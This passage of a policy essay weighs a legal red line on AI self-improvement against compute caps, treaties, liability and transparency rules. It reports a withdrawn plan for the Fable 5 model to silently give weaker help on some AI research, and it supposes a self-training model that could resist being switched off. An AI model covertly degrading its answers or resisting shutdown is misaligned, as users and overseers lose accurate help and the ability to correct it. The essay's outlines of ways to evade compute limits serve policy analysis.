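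Cheats could save time by linking sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million, which is well within a government's budget. Together they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days at full efficiency, but would take longer in practice because of the slow connections between them. The draft forbids linking small groups in this way. To enforce that, inspectors would have to detect the traffic between the groups or the purchase of 1,600 chips.

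### How better algorithms erode the limit

A fixed compute limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. For an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins, the wait on 16 unmonitored chips would shrink like this:

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
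| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the run would no longer need approval. A cheat who waited 18 months for better methods before starting the five-year run could finish it in about two and a half years, including the wait.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. If progress were tenfold a year, the fastest estimate for AI training discussed earlier, then after only two years the 16 chips could do the banned run in 18 days.

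The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs, because better methods let developers build equally capable systems with less compute. This is its most intrusive provision and the hardest to verify, since the research can be done without a data centre. Without it, the regulator would have to lower the compute limit every year and inspect more and more places. Eventually the limit would have to cover ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or that it would be right to try. Automated research, which the red line is meant to stop, would undermine the limit fastest.

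### Why a rival might cheat

Each developer may want everyone to stop but fear being the only one that does. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

A simple calculation shows how much detection a rule needs. Let G be what a country expects to gain if it cheats and nobody notices, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. Cheating pays when

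(1 − p) × G > p × L

Rivals can deter a company or country from crossing the line only if p, the chance of detecting the violation, is greater than G / (G + L), where G is the gain from crossing undetected and L is the loss if caught. If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection chance just above 50% is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must be above 90%.

Self-improvement raises the gain from crossing the line, because a secret lead might grow until nobody could challenge it. It also reduces the loss from being caught, since a country that got far enough ahead might no longer fear sanctions. Inspectors would have to catch the project early, because the threat of being discovered after it had succeeded might not deter anyone.

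But G depends on what leaders believe. If they expect to lose control of a self-improving system, a successful secret project would be a disaster for them too, so G is negative. They would then want to hold back as long as others did, and even imperfect inspections could reassure them. If one government fears losing control and the other thinks only about winning, the cautious one will need much stronger verification. Convincing evidence of the danger could do more for an agreement than better satellite monitoring.

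### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the bid would threaten its survival whether the rival won or lost control of the AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter both sides from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

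The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors pay particular attention to fully autonomous AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion". They want states to make the steps of escalation clear, keep data centres away from cities, and avoid attacks based on misunderstandings. An agreed red line would help prevent such misunderstandings, since each side would know what might provoke an attack.

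The proposal avoids the need for trust, but the attacker still has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor evidence of progress, so a state might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would require clearer and earlier triggers. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR could not tell whether the pace had risen by 1.3 or 3 times, and a foreign spy agency is unlikely to do much better.

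The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. To enforce a red line on AI, a state would have to attack first, in peacetime, over research that its rival could call civilian. The rival might also have nuclear weapons. Sabotage might not work for long, because a developer could keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere.

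Supporters can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to discuss the rules beforehand. That is a good argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but sabotage would be dangerous as the main way to enforce a red line, because the uncertainty that makes verification hard could start a war. The MIRI draft also allows countries to disrupt a forbidden project, but only after inspections, diplomacy and sanctions have had a chance to work.

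### Nuclear tests: limits that followed detection

Governments had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1960 the United States doubted that anyone could reliably identify small underground tests, so it proposed banning only those above seismic magnitude 4.75, then thought to mean about 20 kilotons. By early 1963 it wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

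Nuclear powers settled for limits they could check from a distance. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. A 1974 treaty then limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The difficulty of detecting tests only partly explains this limit, since seismometers could pick up much smaller explosions. Measuring an explosion's size was harder than detecting it.

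In the 1980s, American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 1974 treaty's limit on the size of nuclear tests. They believed this partly because they had misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty finally took effect in 1990 with stronger inspection rules. By 1996 governments were confident enough to draft a ban on all nuclear explosions, backed by a worldwide network of sensors. That network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. The ban has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

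If governments followed this example with AI, they would start with a limit high enough to verify and lower it as detection improved. Ten thousand chips, about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, could perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% use. A limit that outsiders could check mainly by satellite would therefore be about a hundred times as high as the one in MIRI's draft, and would permit considerably more capable models than the draft is meant to prevent.

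The comparison also makes a red line for AI look easier to enforce than it would be, for two reasons. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a computation produces no signal that crosses a border. A given amount of compute also produces a more capable model every year, whereas a kiloton was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974. Nuclear negotiators could therefore take 16 years to agree on how to measure a test, but a delay that long would make a fixed compute limit useless.

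### Germ weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ban is absolute and simple, as many campaigners would like a red line for AI to be, but the convention has no inspectors to check that countries comply. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

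The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a military cause.

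Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss determined cheats and expose defence and commercial secrets. AI companies could raise the same objections. AI research resembles biology more than nuclear testing, because the same laboratory can do permitted or forbidden work, and even a small laboratory can be dangerous.

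Even without inspectors, the Biological Weapons Convention made germ weapons illegitimate, gave law-abiding governments a reason to close their programmes, and may have discouraged others from starting one. A red line for AI without inspectors might have similar effects on companies that care about their reputation and on governments that already doubt the technology. It would do little to stop a country that thought self-improving AI would determine which country dominates the century.

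### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Any agreement that matters has to include the United States and China. The MIRI draft would give each of them a veto over its governing council and let each verify the other's compliance independently. According to the draft, there is no political will for this yet, and the events of September 2026 support that view. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they warned about losing control of AI and about systems getting into the wrong hands.

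Chinese leaders talk about preventing loss of control, as MIRI's collection of their statements shows, but American sceptics question what they mean by it. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, argues that Beijing's AI rules are mainly an instrument of political control, and that China favours the UN because it can build coalitions of developing countries there. Remler writes about China as a threat to American security, and a government can want both political control and protection from runaway AI. But his account suggests an early obstacle, since Beijing prefers to work through the UN and Washington has just rejected that forum.

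Chinese law would make it easier for Beijing to enforce a limit at home. Authorities can demand access to training data and models, and companies cannot easily refuse. But American officials would have to trust the same state not to order a secret project. In the United States, a company could fight a restriction in court, though journalists and former employees might reveal a secret project sooner than in China.

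The two countries' interests also differ. A freeze on frontier AI would preserve an American lead, which China might resent, while Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to cost the United States its lead. Negotiators could tell each side that the deal stops the other from winning, but that would persuade both only if they feared the race more than they hoped to win it. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and stresses how hard it is to verify compliance. OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop, but neither it nor Amodei's company, Anthropic, can make a treaty.

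A comprehensive agreement in the next year therefore looks very unlikely. A narrower one is more plausible, because Trump objected to international governance, and that does not rule out a deal between two governments. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not provide for inspectors, but it concerned a danger that both sides recognised and required little of either. The equivalent for self-improvement might be a hotline for incidents, advance notice of fully automated research, or joint experiments in verification like those of 1988. Scher and colleagues themselves propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and working towards their full treaty.

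### Open weights and distillation

Even if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, they could not recall models people have already downloaded. A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone run, copy and modify it. Remler counts at least seven Chinese companies that offer highly capable models cheaply and with open weights. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February, scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests and can run on Chinese-made Huawei chips.

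Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Since nobody can withdraw the open ones, the MIRI draft limits further training on them to 10^23 FLOP, which would take sixteen chips about six months. But a downloaded model might need little or no further training to serve as an automated researcher. A red line on open models would therefore have to take effect before release, at a lower level of ability than a line for models that stay on guarded servers.

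Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes compute limits less reliable too. The new model can gain abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch, and a limit on its training run does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. The MIRI draft partly covers this by making developers show inspectors the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

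Remler lists distillation among the ways China seeks an advantage in AI, because it can reproduce the abilities of better American models at a fraction of the cost. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, an American pause would deprive Chinese developers of stronger models to learn from, and they would have to make more of the next advances themselves. This weakens the usual argument that a pause would hand China the lead. The same would happen if American companies kept their best models for internal research, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it. Chinese companies would then have more reason to steal the weights.

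## What would the line cost, and would a different kind of rule do better?

A red line that governments could enforce would delay better AI, and some people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured in time. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year, so if AI were going to find a cure, each year of delay could lead to about that many deaths.

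Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that AI can deliver cures so quickly. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and that more computing can't remove those requirements. This is a good reason to doubt Amodei's timetable, but it doesn't make delay harmless, because a drug that enters trials a year late will usually reach patients a year late, however long the trials take.

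A better reply compares the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it could prevent. If a year's delay leads to ten million deaths and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. Even if AI could prevent all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, lowering the chance by one percentage point would be enough. But if a less careful rival uses the year to catch up, the delay harms patients without making anyone safer.

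### Less automated research on safety

A ban on all automated AI research would also stop AI agents from working on AI safety. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers on one alignment problem, and that the company's models helped to find many of the more than 18,000 security issues it has fixed in its own systems.

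The obvious remedy is an exemption for safety and security, like the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait. Such an exemption would be hard to enforce in a law, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. It also wouldn't help with safety problems that appear only in models the line prevents anyone from building. This limitation was more serious in 2023, when, as Amodei argues, models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

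### More power for whoever writes and polices the rule

Karpf wants people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Two episodes from 2026 support Karpf's worry about companies that set their own limits.

In June, Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would deliberately give weaker help with some AI research without telling the user. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Other researchers were outraged too, and the company withdrew the policy.

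In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

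Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. The leaked version of that draft would have made automated research very hard to stop, because building a successor AI is rarely an imminent threat to 50 people.

But leaving the companies alone would not reduce their power. Karpf himself thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment is the worst arrangement available. His argument is a reason to keep companies from drafting the rule, but it doesn't show that there should be no rule. Governments can misuse such a rule too, for example by approving a favoured company's research and halting a critic's. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit this but make decisions slower.

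### Less attention to present harms

Legislatures can deal with more than one problem, which is an easy reply to Mhairi Aitken's complaint that talk of rogue AI distracts from the people who build it. The 2025 appeal against superintelligence lists job losses and lost civil liberties alongside extinction.

A stronger version of the complaint is that people could lose state protections against harms they already suffer in exchange for federal rules on a harm that may never happen. American bills on catastrophic risk often limit what states may do. A House draft from June would have made large developers address and disclose such risks, but barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe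 models*, describes a September draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

A red line doesn't require that bargain. Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Anthropic's leaked draft would keep state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. But supporters who refuse the bargain may lack the votes.

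### Would a limit on AI research alone spare the benefits?

A rule that restricted only AI research would let doctors, engineers and teachers go on using AI. Anthropic estimated that its withdrawn Fable policy would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Narayanan argues that today's models already have most of AI's economic potential, and that people will realise it over decades by reorganising their work, even if the models stop improving.

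However, the 0.03% counts requests and says nothing about their importance. If curing a disease takes a model several generations better than today's, slowing the research that leads to that model also delays the cure. A limit on AI research spares the benefits of existing models and postpones those of future ones, by an amount that depends on the rule:

- **A waiting period** costs little. Suppose a new model lets a company work at twice its old pace, and the previous model at 1.7 times. During a 90-day wait, the company does what would have taken about 76 days with the new model, so it loses two weeks.
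- **A ban on research without people** costs whatever time human involvement takes. OpenAI says in a statement quoted by Narayanan that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised". If they mean it, a legal ban would cost their companies little for now.
- **A ban on any use of AI in AI research** would be expensive. On METR's rough estimates for Anthropic, it would cut the pace of progress by more than a third.

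The wording also matters for other sciences, since a biologist who trains a small neural network to predict protein shapes is doing AI research too. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies only to work on future frontier models, so it wouldn't affect the biologist.

### Could companies trade a threshold for protection from lawsuits?

A company that stayed below the line, or had permission to cross it, could argue in court that it had done everything the law required. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care rather than a complete defence, but Congress can change that.

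A licence for self-improving AI could either block lawsuits by people the AI injures or leave them open, depending on how the statute is written. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a heart catheter could not sue under state law, because the federal regulator had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding requirements of their own. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient who had lost an arm sue over a drug whose label the same regulator had approved, because Congress had written no such bar for prescription drugs.

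Few people openly defend a liability shield. Brakel said that governments "absolutely must not" build one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to make developers liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later he told the companies "We cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). Amodei also says that compliance should not protect a company. One sentence in the law could settle the matter by stating that compliance is not a defence and does not displace claims under state law. A company that lobbied against that sentence would be showing that it wanted protection from liability.

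### The company that releases nothing

To compare the red line with other rules, suppose a company stops selling its models and keeps the best ones for itself. Its AI agents choose the experiments, run them and judge the results, and each model trains its successor, while a few managers read summaries. Nobody outside the company has been harmed so far. A red line on research without meaningful human involvement would cover this company, provided inspectors knew about the research.

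**A limit on training compute** would stop the company's next very large run, whether or not it planned to release the model. Between large runs, its agents could keep finding better methods in small experiments. The limit would also block a large, closely supervised run in which people had done all the research. Blocking that run would help if size itself is dangerous, but would be unnecessary if the model would have been harmless.

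**Rules on harmful uses** would not affect the company, because it isn't using its models to defraud, spy on or discriminate against anyone. These rules are still the best tool for those harms, which a red line on self-improvement would not cover.

**Duties on the largest developers** depend on how the law measures size. California's SB 53 applies its main duties above $500 million in annual revenue, so a company funded by investors and selling nothing could fall below the threshold. A test based on research spending or total compute would still include it. Lawmakers and companies are already moving towards wider duties. In July, Illinois adopted compulsory outside safety audits with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it by requiring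 developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). Amodei's outline, which goes furthest, would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and would let testers block internal training. Without the power to block training, a company could assess its risks, report the results and continue.

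**Liability** applies only after someone is harmed. The prospect of a lawsuit might make the company more careful beforehand, but that incentive is too weak for the largest dangers. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and its research has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $10 billion on prevention, even though spending $100 billion would be worthwhile. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could sue. Liability, the rule Bessent prefers, suits ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes. Lawmakers could still strengthen it, and in October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down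 On AI Harms*.

**Transparency alone** would let officials see what the company was doing, if the law covered unreleased models. It is the least burdensome of these rules and would hinder science almost not at all. But if a company accurately reported that its agents were running the whole laboratory, no one would have the power to intervene.

| Rule | Does it reach the company? | What does it catch that the line misses? |
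|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Only at the next large run | Very large models that people design |
| Rules on harmful uses | No | Fraud, surveillance and other present harms |
| Duties on the largest developers | Yes, unless the test is revenue | Risks unrelated to AI research |
| Liability | Only after harm | Any injury a court can trace to the developer |
| Transparency | Yes, if it covers internal models | Problems that nobody thought to prohibit |
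| Ban on superintelligence | Only near the end | Superintelligence that people build themselves |

### The 2025 call to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built and controlled safely, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) notes that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed. Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement asks for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one campaigners proposed in 2023.

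Supporters have some evidence that the public agrees. A poll quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The organisers also deny that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits, saying in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could still help solve the world's most pressing problems. This argument is more convincing for the benefits Narayanan has in mind, which come from using AI well, than for cures that only a superhuman scientist could find.

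A ban on superintelligence would address what most people fear more directly than a ban on automating AI research. It would also cover a company whose human researchers built a superintelligence without much help from AI. But a company that releases nothing could comply with the ban until very late. Its models might be mediocre at most things but excellent at AI research, and then improve by several generations between two inspections. By the time an inspector could prove that a model was superintelligent, the model might be able to resist being switched off. To enforce the ban, a government would need to stop developers at an earlier point, and the automation of AI research is an obvious candidate.

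### AI as a normal technology

Some critics think capability thresholds are the wrong tool altogether. The best-known version of this view appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, since owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. On this view, what a model can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to its effect on the world, so governments should concentrate on how people use AI and on making society more resilient.

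Narayanan gave new evidence for this in the July keynote. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% could always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, or it could fail at any of them without warning. A business could safely use the first agent but not the second. He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

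He separates four things that people often treat as one: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none of them implies the others. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. Software has been able to do that for years, and a loosely worded red line would prohibit it too.

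One critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that doesn't refute the essay. A more serious problem for its theory is a company that releases nothing and uses its models for its own research. Hospitals and law firms have patients, clients and regulators to consider, so they adopt AI slowly, which delays its effects on them. The company has none of these obstacles and can reorganise itself in weeks.

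Narayanan seems to have moved towards accepting this exception. In earlier remarks quoted by O'Reilly, he did not expect self-improvement to "be an exception to these patterns". By July 2026, he was saying that the theory holds unless there is a discontinuity, which self-improvement could cause, though he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". In September, he still expected people to remain a bottleneck, because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task for AI, and he thought this was good because it keeps people in control. But he wrote that "full" self-improvement could break the balance between people and AI, and he called it "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute, superintelligence or harm.

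A leading sceptic of capability thresholds now favours regulating the closed loop because he wants to protect people's role in AI research. That role depends on how a company sets up its research, not on how clever its models are. He similarly says that AI that owned companies and fired people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy even if it were perfectly aligned. A critic can therefore reject every measure of intelligence or speed and still support a rule that people must stay in charge of building AI.

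### Which rules fit together?

Transparency rules and duties on large developers would make the line easier to enforce, because they produce the records that inspectors need. A compute register would help inspectors find a company that had stopped releasing models. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful below the line, as long as compliance was no defence in law. A government could adopt rules on harmful uses whatever it decided about self-improvement.

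A strong enough licensing system might make the line unnecessary. If an authority could refuse any frontier training run or internal deployment that lacked an adequate safety case, it could stop even a company that releases nothing, and it wouldn't have to decide whether the company's research counted as self-improvement. Amodei's legislative outline comes close to this. The reason to add a separate line would then be that it binds the authority as well as the company. Officials under pressure from investors or generals might approve a dangerous project one concession at a time, and a legal prohibition would force them to ask the legislature first.

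A freeze on both large training runs and research into better methods, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would also prevent nearly everything the red line is meant to prevent. But it would block much more progress, because it would stop people as well as AI from making general-purpose models more capable. A government that wanted to keep most of that progress, and mainly feared losing human control over it, would have a reason to choose the narrower red line.
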